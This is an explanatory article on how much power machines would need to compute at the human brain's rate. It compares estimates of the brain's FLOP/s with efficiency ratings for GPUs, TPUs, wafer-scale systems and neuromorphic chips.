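# The power and cost of brain-scale computing on GPUs, neuromorphic chips and wafer-scale systems

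## What is being compared and in which units

Brain-scale computing is computing at roughly the rate of the human brain. The brain uses about 20 watts, while a single data-centre processor can draw 700 watts, and operators install such processors by the thousand. The difference in power between the brain and a machine that matches its rate depends on how fast the brain computes and how much computation the machine gets out of each watt, and both numbers are open to dispute. The candidate machines are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which do most of today's AI work; wafer-scale systems, each with a single processor as large as a whole silicon wafer; and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of neural circuits.

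### The basic calculation

In its simplest form the question is one division:

power needed (watts) = brain operations per second ÷ machine operations per second per watt

Suppose the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and a hypothetical machine performs 10^12 operations per second for each watt it draws. To match the brain, the machine would need 1,000 watts, fifty times the 20 watts the brain uses.

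Versions of this calculation have circulated for at least twenty years. In *You're a Dim Bulb*, Zimmer (2006) relayed an estimate from the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen that the brain handles 10^16 synaptic events per second on 10 watts, and that a computer as powerful would need 1 gigawatt. A synaptic event is one spike (a neuron's electrical pulse) passing through one synapse, the junction between two neurons. Boahen's numbers imply that the computer would use 100 nanojoules per event.

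For machines, the usual unit is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers held in a binary form of scientific notation. Neural networks consist mostly of multiply-accumulates, in which the chip multiplies an input by a weight (one of the model's learned numbers) and adds the product to a running total. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Multiplying a B-by-D matrix by a D-by-F matrix takes BDF multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 2BDF operations. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation halves the reported speed of the same chip. For whole-number arithmetic, manufacturers use TOPS, trillions of operations per second, instead of teraflops.

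Efficiency is given in either teraflops per watt or picojoules per operation, and the two are reciprocals. A watt is one joule per second, so 1 teraflop per watt (10^12 operations per second per watt) equals 10^12 operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses 10^-12 joules, or 1 picojoule. At 2 teraflops per watt, each operation uses half a picojoule.

The brain's speed is by far the less certain input. The hypothetical machine would draw 100 watts at the low reference rate of 10^14 FLOP/s, 1 kilowatt at the central rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and 100 kilowatts at the high rate of 10^17 FLOP/s. Some researchers doubt that FLOP/s suits a nervous system at all. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* calls the conversion to FLOP/s far from trivial and possibly a mismeasurement.

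### Four choices behind an efficiency figure

The machine's efficiency depends on the number format, how zeros are treated, whether the speed is peak or achieved, and where power is measured, even though it looks more certain because manufacturers publish speed and power on their datasheets.

A number format fixes how many bits represent each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16, but circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and use less energy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI chips, lists the B200, a 2024 GPU from the American chip maker NVIDIA, at 6.2×10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 2.2×10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix-multiplying circuits. Part of that increase comes from the special circuits rather than the shorter numbers. Below 16 bits, the rated speed roughly doubles each time the number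 of bits halves. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* lists the same chip at 4.5×10^15 FLOP/s with eight bits and 9×10^15 with four. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, found that 8-bit integers remain the default for running finished models and 16-bit formats the default for training them, though developers have had some success training in eight and even four bits. It is not obvious which format is right for a brain. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, uses an estimate that a synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits, which would favour the short formats, but the analogy is loose because a synapse is not a stored number.

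A chip can skip multiplications by zero because they add nothing to the result. Recent NVIDIA GPUs do so when two weights in every group of four are zero. A sparse rating counts the skipped multiplications as done, while a dense rating assumes that the chip performs every one. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100, the GPU that appears most often in comparisons with the brain, at 1,979 teraflops in 16-bit formats, but notes that the speed is half as high without sparsity. A model whose weights do not fit the pattern gets about 989 teraflops from the chip, and most comparisons should start from that figure.

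Peak speed is the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle, and utilisation is the share of that peak a real task reaches. According to How To Scale Your Model, the H100 and B200 usually top out at 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, while Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) come closer to 95%. These figures are for large matrix products with plenty of data on hand. Utilisation is much lower when a language model generates one token (a word-fragment) at a time for a single user. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, so the chip performs one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second but reads only 3.35×10^12 bytes in that time, so memory reads limit it to about 0.3% of its peak.

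Finally, a power figure depends on how much of the system it covers. The H100's 700 watts is a maximum for the GPU alone. A server adds ordinary processors, memory and fans, and a data centre adds networking, power conversion and cooling; the total per machine is its facility power. Published tables mix these levels. Reuther and colleagues plot peak speed against peak power for more than a hundred commercial products, using the power of a bare chip, a card or a whole system depending on what the maker publishes. Their plot shows the H100 as a card and Cerebras's wafer-scale machines as complete systems, so comparing the two points means comparing one component with an entire computer.

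The energy reported for a computation depends on which equipment is counted. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. The accelerators used 58% of this, the host processors and their memory 25%, idle machines held in reserve 10%, and cooling and other overhead 8%. The total was therefore 1.72 times the accelerator energy. If they had counted only the accelerators, in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they would have reported 0.10 watt-hours.

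All four choices meet in a number from Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*. Their table of neuromorphic processors includes the H100 for comparison, at 5.65 TOPS per watt. That is NVIDIA's sparse 8-bit rating, 3,958 trillion operations per second, divided by 700 watts. Changing one choice at a time gives:

| Basis for the H100 | Trillion operations per second per watt | Power for 10^15 operations per second |
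|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, sparse, peak, chip power | 5.65 | 177 W |
| 8-bit, dense, peak, chip power | 2.83 | 354 W |
| 16-bit, dense, peak, chip power | 1.41 | 707 W |
| 16-bit, dense, 80% utilisation, chip power | 1.13 | 884 W |
| 16-bit, dense, 80% utilisation, with host, idle machines and overhead | 0.66 | 1,520 W |

The last row is rough because the factor of 1.72 comes from Google's fleet, not H100 servers specifically. Even so, estimates for the same chip and the same assumed brain differ by more than a factor of eight without any arithmetic errors.

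### How the three kinds of hardware work

Much of the difference between the machines comes from how far their data travels. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. Designers mainly use two types of memory. SRAM sits on the processor and is very fast, but each bit takes six transistors and a lot of area. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked beside the processor and holds far more in the same space, but is slower to access.

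A GPU keeps most of its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs*, the H100 has 132 cores that specialise in multiplying matrices. Olin-Ammentorp lists the chip's memory as 34 megabytes of registers next to the arithmetic units, 50 megabytes of shared cache and 80 gigabytes of HBM. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights fills 10 gigabytes, so nearly all of it has to sit in HBM and stream through the cache to the cores again for each token. A GPU assigns work to its cores as the program runs, so a programmer can change the code and have it running again within minutes. TPUs and several rival accelerators also pair matrix units with HBM, but they follow a schedule that a compiler sets in advance.

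A wafer-scale system uses SRAM for memory, with a small portion beside each core. Reuther and colleagues class the Cerebras machines as microcore meshes, a type with anywhere from hundreds of cores to a million. The operator loads the program and the weights before the run starts, and the weights stay in place while intermediate results pass from core to core. This avoids most of the long trips to memory, but it makes the system less flexible, because each new model must be loaded and a compiler may need minutes or hours to fit it to the mesh. SRAM also takes up so much space that even a machine like the Cerebras CS-3 may need external memory for a large model, as Olin-Ammentorp points out.

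Neuromorphic chips also put memory next to the computing units. Katti and colleagues describe a network of neural units that communicate by spikes. Each unit is a small circuit whose internal state changes with time and with the signals it receives through adjustable synapses. A synapse is active only when a spike arrives, so energy use depends more on the amount of activity than on the size of the network. Intel's Loihi 2 and the SpiNNaker2 chip implement this digitally, with SRAM close to the processing. Other designs, such as IBM's experimental HERMES, multiply inside the memory cells, using the cells' electrical resistance. These analogue cells drift and vary from one to the next, which is one reason they are further from the market.

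Neuromorphic chips have their own unit, synaptic events per second, which has no fixed conversion to FLOP/s. An event may require a single addition, or much more arithmetic if the neuron model is detailed.

### The brain's 20 watts

*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) gives the usual figures for the brain: 2% of the body's weight, 20% of its metabolic load and 20 watts. The 400 kilocalories a day in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* work out to a similar figure, a little over 19 watts. Some estimates are lower, such as the 12 watts in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, but a factor of less than two hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about the brain's speed.

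Only part of the 20 watts goes to what an engineer would call computation. According to *The metabolic costs of cognition*, a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), signalling uses about 70% of the energy in grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most synapses. The rest keeps neurons at their resting voltage and maintains the cells. In white matter, the long-distance wiring, signalling uses only 18%. Concentrating on a task adds only 5% to the brain's energy use at rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) attributes half or more of the brain's total energy use to maintaining voltages across neurons' membranes. That is hard to reconcile with the grey-matter figures unless it includes restoring the voltage after each signal.

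Counting only computation gives an even smaller figure. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) separates the energy a neuron uses to combine signals from the energy used to send them elsewhere. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts cortical computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. Comparing the 0.1 watts with a GPU's 700 watts would unfairly make the brain look 200 times more efficient than the 20-watt figure does, because the GPU's figure includes the energy used to move data and the current that leaks through idle circuits, which no one proposes to deduct. Olin-Ammentorp likewise argues that the brain's total should include the energy for regulating the body and processing the senses, since neither is optional. The 20 watts is then roughly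 the brain's equivalent of system power. Adding the rest of the body, which feeds and cools the brain much as a data centre powers and cools its machines, would bring the figure to about 100 watts.

### Four meanings of "brain-scale"

The power a machine needs depends on what it has to match. If it has to match the brain's number of operations per second, the power can be modest. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses to get 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 synaptic events per second. At one operation per event and the H100's rated dense 16-bit throughput, that takes 50 to 500 watts.

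Storing the synapses takes many more GPUs than performing their operations. At 4.7 bits each, the same synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, which would fill the HBM of about 740 to 7,400 H100s. At full power, those GPUs would draw 0.5 to 5 megawatts, most of it for arithmetic beyond the operation count.

A running simulation has to update every neuron and synapse as time passes, and the published figures for this are even larger, though older. *AHaH Computing* describes an IBM simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. It ran slower than real time on 147,456 processors and drew about 2.9 megawatts. The paper estimates that scaling it up to a human cortex in real time would take more than 7 gigawatts.

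A comparison based on equal work counts only the results, not how the brain gets them. People speak at about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain spends 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this figure with public measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA GPUs and found that the models used less energy per word. They did so only with batching, in which the GPU serves many users each time it reads the weights, whereas a brain uses 6 joules per word in a single conversation.

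## Estimates of how fast the brain computes

Researchers cannot directly measure the brain's speed in operations per second, so they infer it, mostly from the number of signals that pass between neurons. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s, largely because they are estimating different things. A program that can do what a brain does may need far less computing than one that tracks every molecule in a brain.

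*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asks the narrower question of how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when the only known example is an old one over the same river. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer. He assumes the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, so a machine could reach his number and still fail for lack of either.

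### Counting spikes through synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which budgets enough operations to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. For ordinary signals the budget is a product of three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

The brain has about 86 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Synapses are hard to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope can show them, and they begin to decay soon after death. The AI Impacts page *Brain performance in TEPS* gives a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2×10^14.

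Recordings from living animals mostly show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second, although some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. Carlsmith relies chiefly on a 2003 energy calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 with parameters that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Electrode recordings probably give rates that are too high, because experimenters find active cells more easily than quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

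| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The number of operations per spike adds as much uncertainty as the other two factors combined, and it is the hardest of the three to estimate. Better microscopes and electrodes should narrow the ranges for synapse count and firing rate, but the number of operations per spike depends on which details of a synapse matter for thought, and nobody knows that yet.

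Older estimates used the same formula with higher firing rates. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes per second and got 10^16 operations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second, counted five bits for each, and got 10^17. Boahen's 10^16 synaptic events per second also requires about 10 spikes per second, even with 10^15 synapses. That is more than five times the rate at which, by Lennie's estimate, the cortex would use all of the brain's energy. Carlsmith warns against treating the many estimates of this kind as confirmation of one another, because they would all be wrong if the basic approach were wrong.

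### Whether a spike equals one multiplication

Olin-Ammentorp equates each synaptic event with one multiplication, while conceding that the comparison is "undoubtedly reductive". One operation is about right for the simplest model of a synapse, but that operation is an addition. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can add that amount to a running total. No multiplication is needed because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Artificial networks multiply as well as add, because the number that one unit passes to the next resembles a firing rate rather than a single spike. That makes two operations per connection, but a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so this works out to fewer than two operations per spike.

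These additions need little precision. Besides the estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, Carlsmith cites 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage and evidence that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. He guesses that eight bits would be enough. If so, a chip's 8-bit rating is a fairer basis for comparison with the brain than its 16-bit rating.

Real synapses do more than add. They release their chemical transmitter unreliably, with a probability per spike that ranges from under 10% at some synapses to over 90% at others. Imitating this probably takes little computation, since computers can generate random numbers easily, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might use the randomness in more complicated ways. The effect of a spike also lasts for a while, as ion channels in the receiving cell open and close. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who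 has also estimated the brain's speed, allows 40 operations per spike to model that response over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 operations covers this and leaves room for things he may have missed.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so this might seem a negligible cost. But a program may have to recalculate each neuron every millisecond, while the neuron itself fires only once in one to ten seconds, and the saving disappears. Carlsmith's budgets for 10^11 neurons depend on how detailed the neuron model is:

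| Model of each neuron | Operations per time step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial networks | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce known firing patterns | 13 per 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model: equations for the currents through ion channels | 120 per 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer artificial network standing in for one neuron | 10^7 per 1 ms | about 10^21 |

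The last row comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron. This took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty came from that receptor and not from the model's overall level of detail.

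This is the best evidence for a very high rate, but Carlsmith gives it limited weight. Beniaguev's group expected that someone could find a smaller network, and they predicted the neuron's voltage as well as its individual spikes, which may be more than thinking requires. The work was also unpublished when he wrote. Even if predicting a neuron takes a lot of computation, the neuron may not do that much useful computation itself, just as a hurricane that a supercomputer struggles to predict can't necessarily do the supercomputer's work.

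The shape of a neuron gives some reason to expect a lower operation count. Its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can transform their inputs before passing them to the cell body. In Carlsmith's worked example, a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold takes 1,010 operations. Giving it ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises the total to 1,120. A dendritic tree cannot have more branch points than inputs, so branching can raise the total by a factor of at most about 11. This limit holds only if the model already processes every input at every time step. If the model processes inputs only when a spike arrives but has to recalculate hundreds of branches every millisecond, the branches could multiply the total by 100 or more.

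The amount of computation needed for learning is also very uncertain. Carlsmith expects it to fit within the same 1 to 100 operations per spike, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording disagreed and argued for an estimate that includes tracking changes in ion channels, which would require more computation. The brain's other signals probably add little by comparison. Neuropeptides, for instance, spread slowly through groups of cells, and a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them.

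One operation per spike is therefore a usable minimum, not a conversion rate.

### Scaling up from the retina and visual cortex

The functional method estimates the brain's computing speed without counting spikes. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and multiplies the computer's speed by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of the longer study, applies this method to the retina and the visual cortex.

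Some estimates scale up from the retina, because experimenters can control the light that enters it and record the spikes that leave through about a million nerve fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second would match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina also anticipates motion and adjusts to changes in lighting. Artificial networks that predict its output more fully would need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The two estimates for the retina alone differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Scaling up is also uncertain because the retina is more specialised than the rest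 of the brain and changes less with experience.

The visual cortex can be compared with image classifiers such as EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 10^9 operations to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. If the visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, scaling by neuron count gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is surely too low, since the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and image classifiers make mistakes that people do not. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low, and the retinal networks as even weaker evidence that it is much too low.

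In 2019, Eric Drexler applied the functional method to a wider set of tasks. He started from deep-learning systems for vision, speech recognition and translation, and judged that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough to match the brain's capacity.

### Counting the traffic

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer moves messages internally. The benchmark times a search that must follow every link in a large random network of points. AI Impacts treats the brain as such a network, with neurons as points and synapses as links, and counts each spike through a synapse as one traversal. It multiplies 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. The record for a computer in 2014 was 2.3×10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

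AI Impacts also converted its TEPS estimate into FLOP/s. In a small sample of computers, the ratio was about 1.7 billion TEPS per teraFLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s. This is the main example of what Carlsmith calls the communication method, which he discusses only briefly and did not vet.

The conversion from TEPS is the weak step because it assumes nearly 600 operations for every link followed. Supercomputers have that much arithmetic because their makers competed on arithmetic benchmarks for decades, and nothing suggests that a brain has the same balance. The method is also less independent than AI Impacts hoped, since the brain's TEPS figure is again based on the synapse count. The figure is more useful as a minimum for communication, because a computer that simulates every spike must deliver at least that many messages each second.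 Even for this purpose, the benchmark only loosely resembles a brain, as each point in it has about 32 links, while a neuron has several thousand.

### Why Carlsmith favours 10^15

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. The 10^15 figure is the middle of his mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale. He writes in the summary that he finds the arguments for numbers below 10^13 more convincing than those for numbers above 10^17. Neurons are noisy, and many of them do overlapping work, so a model might not need to include each one. The brain also evolved under tight limits on space and energy and could never be redesigned from scratch, so an engineer might do the same work with less computation.

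The physical minimum energy for erasing a bit appears to limit the brain to around 10^22 operations per second, far above the other estimates in this section.

Carlsmith himself says the judgement is tentative. The experts he consulted may have leaned towards low numbers, and it is generally easier to argue that a given amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary. Neuroscientists cannot yet check the answer even in a tiny animal. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle, so the failure is better evidence of how poorly researchers understand neurons than of how fast neurons compute.

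### The case for 10^14 or less

Multiplying AI Impacts' synapse count by Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second gives 3 to 5×10^13 synaptic events per second. If each event counts as one operation, the estimate for the brain falls below 10^14 FLOP/s.

Advocates of a low rate add that anyone who understood the brain's methods would not need to imitate its neurons. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes far more computation than doing the sum directly. Carlsmith gives the example of a locust neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions. It seems to use elaborate electrical processes to compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer could do in a few instructions. If much of the brain is like this, even one operation per spike is too high an estimate.

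The shortcuts are mostly unknown, and without them the low count suits some hardware much better than others. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, only one synapse in 1,000 to 10,000 receives a spike in a given millisecond, and the low count includes only those synapses. A GPU's sparsity feature skips only two of every four multiplications. A machine that updated all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. A rate of 10^14 per second is therefore plausible for a neuromorphic chip that works only when spikes arrive, or for a program that uses a better method, but it is optimistic for a GPU that simulates a brain neuron by neuron.

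### The case for 10^18 and above

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate the brain's maximum at 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. Their best evidence concerns spike timing. They simulated small, densely connected groups of neurons, which they call neural spheres, and ran one group of five neurons from 221,551 starting conditions. Even among 1,000 similar starts, most of the resulting activity was only weakly correlated. If brains use such differences, the exact time of a spike carries information that a spike count misses. Some nervous systems clearly do use precise timing. Barn owls, for example, locate sounds with spikes timed to a millisecond or less.

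The step from there to 6.24×10^18 is much less convincing. Ma and Guo first estimate that the brain can store 7.48×10^18 bytes, by counting the patterns neurons could produce if they could distinguish moments one Planck time (5.39×10^-44 seconds) apart. Neurons respond over milliseconds, which is about 10^40 times longer. Ma and Guo then assume that the brain processes this entire store every 50 milliseconds, with one operation for every three 64-bit numbers. Their other, more conservative storage estimate of 8.24×10^15 bytes would give about 7×10^15 FLOP/s under the same formula.

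Ma and Guo also make a second estimate, using a more familiar method. They multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, which gives 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s. Those firing rates are the maximum that a neuron's recovery time allows, and by Lennie's figures the brain could not sustain even 1% of that rate. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same formula gives 9×10^12 to 9×10^14 FLOP/s, which almost exactly matches Carlsmith's count of synaptic events. Ma and Guo themselves say that the brain needs a different measure from FLOP/s.

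Other high estimates come from people who want to copy a brain in detail. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed for whole brain emulation, a simulation faithful enough to reproduce a particular brain, at increasing levels of detail. Carlsmith gives their figures as 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for the chemistry of metabolism, 10^27 for the states of protein complexes and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, the consensus was for a level of detail between the spiking network and metabolism, although people who attend such a workshop are unlikely to be a neutral sample.

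The argument for planning on these numbers is caution. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that until we know which details a model can leave out, we should focus on the most conservative estimates. That makes sense for someone who has to guarantee a faithful copy, but it is a poor guide to how much computing it takes to match the brain's abilities, since most molecular events in a cell probably never affect the signals it sends.

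### The brain's own operations per watt

Dividing the brain's synaptic events per second by its power gives an efficiency that can be compared with a chip's. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 events per second, at 20 watts, gives 3.5 to 35 tera-operations per second per watt, or 0.29 to 0.029 picojoules per event. The H100 is rated at 2.83 tera-operations per second per watt for dense 8-bit arithmetic, so by these figures the brain is 1.2 to 12 times as efficient. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison fall below 3.5, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it.

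The figure for the brain is much less certain than a chip's. It is based on one operation per event, but chip makers count a multiply-accumulate as two, which would put the brain at 7 to 70. Counting each event as 100 operations would give 350 to 3,500, and Boahen's older numbers imply 1,000. Nearly all of this variation comes from the assumed speed, so a claim that the brain is a thousand times more efficient than a GPU depends mostly on how much computing a spike is taken to represent.

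### The three reference rates

Three rates span most of the range that the evidence supports.

| Reference rate | FLOP/s | One way to reach it | Brain's efficiency at 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 10^14 events per second × 1 operation | 5 teraflops per watt |
| Central | 10^15 | 10^14 events per second × 10 operations | 50 teraflops per watt |
| High | 10^17 | 10^15 events per second × 100 operations | 5,000 teraflops per watt |

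The low rate is based on one operation per synaptic event, with an event rate close to the bottom of Olin-Ammentorp's range and within the AI Impacts range. A rate of 10^13 would require the fewest synapses, the slowest firing and the least computation per spike all at once, or a shortcut that nobody has yet found.

Carlsmith judges that the central rate is more likely than not to be enough. It allows about ten operations per event at the low event rate, or one at the highest. It is also roughly the rate needed to run the Izhikevich model for every neuron.

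The high rate is the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. It is also enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, which he considers more detail than the brain's abilities require, and it falls within the range that AI Impacts derived from traversed edges. Higher rates would be needed for detailed emulation, or if single neurons are as complex as Beniaguev's networks. A spiking emulation at Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 FLOP/s would need ten times as much power as computing at the high rate on the same hardware.

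## Manufacturers' ratings for GPUs and other AI accelerators

To match the brain's efficiency, a chip would need 5 teraflops per watt at the low reference rate, 50 at the central rate and 5,000 at the high rate. None of the accelerators below has a dense rating near 50. The newest easily exceed 5 with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers but reach only 2 or 3 with 16-bit numbers, so the number format affects the comparison with the brain more than the choice of manufacturer does.

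### Speed and power, chip by chip

The table gives each chip's dense peak speed in petaflops (10^15 FLOP/s), followed in brackets by teraflops per watt of chip power.

| Chip | Status | Chip power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | History | – | 0.12 | – | – |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | History | 250 W | 0.31 (1.2) | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | History | 700 W | 0.99 (1.4) | 1.98 (2.8) | – |
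| Meta MTIA v1 and v2 (2023–24) | History | – | 0.05–0.18 (up to 2.1) | – | – |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | Last generation | 1,000 W | 2.2 (2.2) | 4.5 (4.5) | 9 (9) |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | Last generation | 1,400 W | 2.5 (1.8) | 5 (3.6) | 10 (7.1) |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | Last generation | about 1,000 W | – | 4.6 (4.6) | – |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | Current | 1,800–2,300 W | 4 (1.7–2.2) | 17.5 (7.6–9.7) | 35 (15–19) |
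| AMD MI455X (2026) | Current | about 1,700 W | 5 (3.0) | 20.1 (11.8) | 40.3 (23.7) |
| Google TPU 8t (2026) | Current | – | – | – | 12.6 (9–16) |
| Groq 3 LPU (2026) | Current | 600 W, unconfirmed | – | 1.2 (2.0) | – |

The speeds are fairly reliable. Those of the older NVIDIA and Meta chips come mostly from Epoch AI, and those of the two newest GPUs come from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet and AMD's product page. The MI355X's 8-bit speed is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists it as 10 petaflops but also describes the MI455X as up to four times as fast in that format, which implies 5 petaflops.

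The wattages are less certain. A compilation by Sun puts the B200 at 1,000 watts, or up to 1,200 in the GB200, a module that combines two of the GPUs with a CPU. The MI355X's 1,400 watts comes from Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts* (2025). NVIDIA first announced Rubin at 1,800 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts for Rubin and a projection of 1,700 for the MI455X. *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* (Philpot, 2026) lists both Rubin figures as settings an operator can choose. NVIDIA publishes only one set of speeds for Rubin, which the chip presumably reaches only at the higher setting. The A100's 250 watts is for a plug-in card, while the H100's 700 is for the more powerful server module, so the improvement in efficiency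 between them looks smaller than it was.

The efficiency of Google's TPUs is uncertain because their power use has to be estimated from comparisons with other chips. xpu.pub reports that Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. At 1,000 watts, Ironwood's 4.6 petaflops work out to 4.6 teraflops per watt. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives Ironwood 2.8 times the H100's performance per watt, which would be 7.9 teraflops per watt if both figures are for 8-bit arithmetic. According to ServeTheHome, Google's new training chip, the TPU 8t, has about twice Ironwood's performance per watt, so it could reach 9 to 16 teraflops per watt. Much of that doubling may come from the TPU 8t's support for 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood lacks.

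Google also makes the TPU 8i for inference (running a finished model), but the number format behind its rated speed is unclear. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic for 1,152 chips, or about 10 petaflops each. It also describes the 8t, rated at 12.6 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, as about 25% faster than the 8i. That compares the two chips in the same format only if the 8i's figure is also for 4-bit arithmetic, in which case its 8-bit speed is probably half as high.

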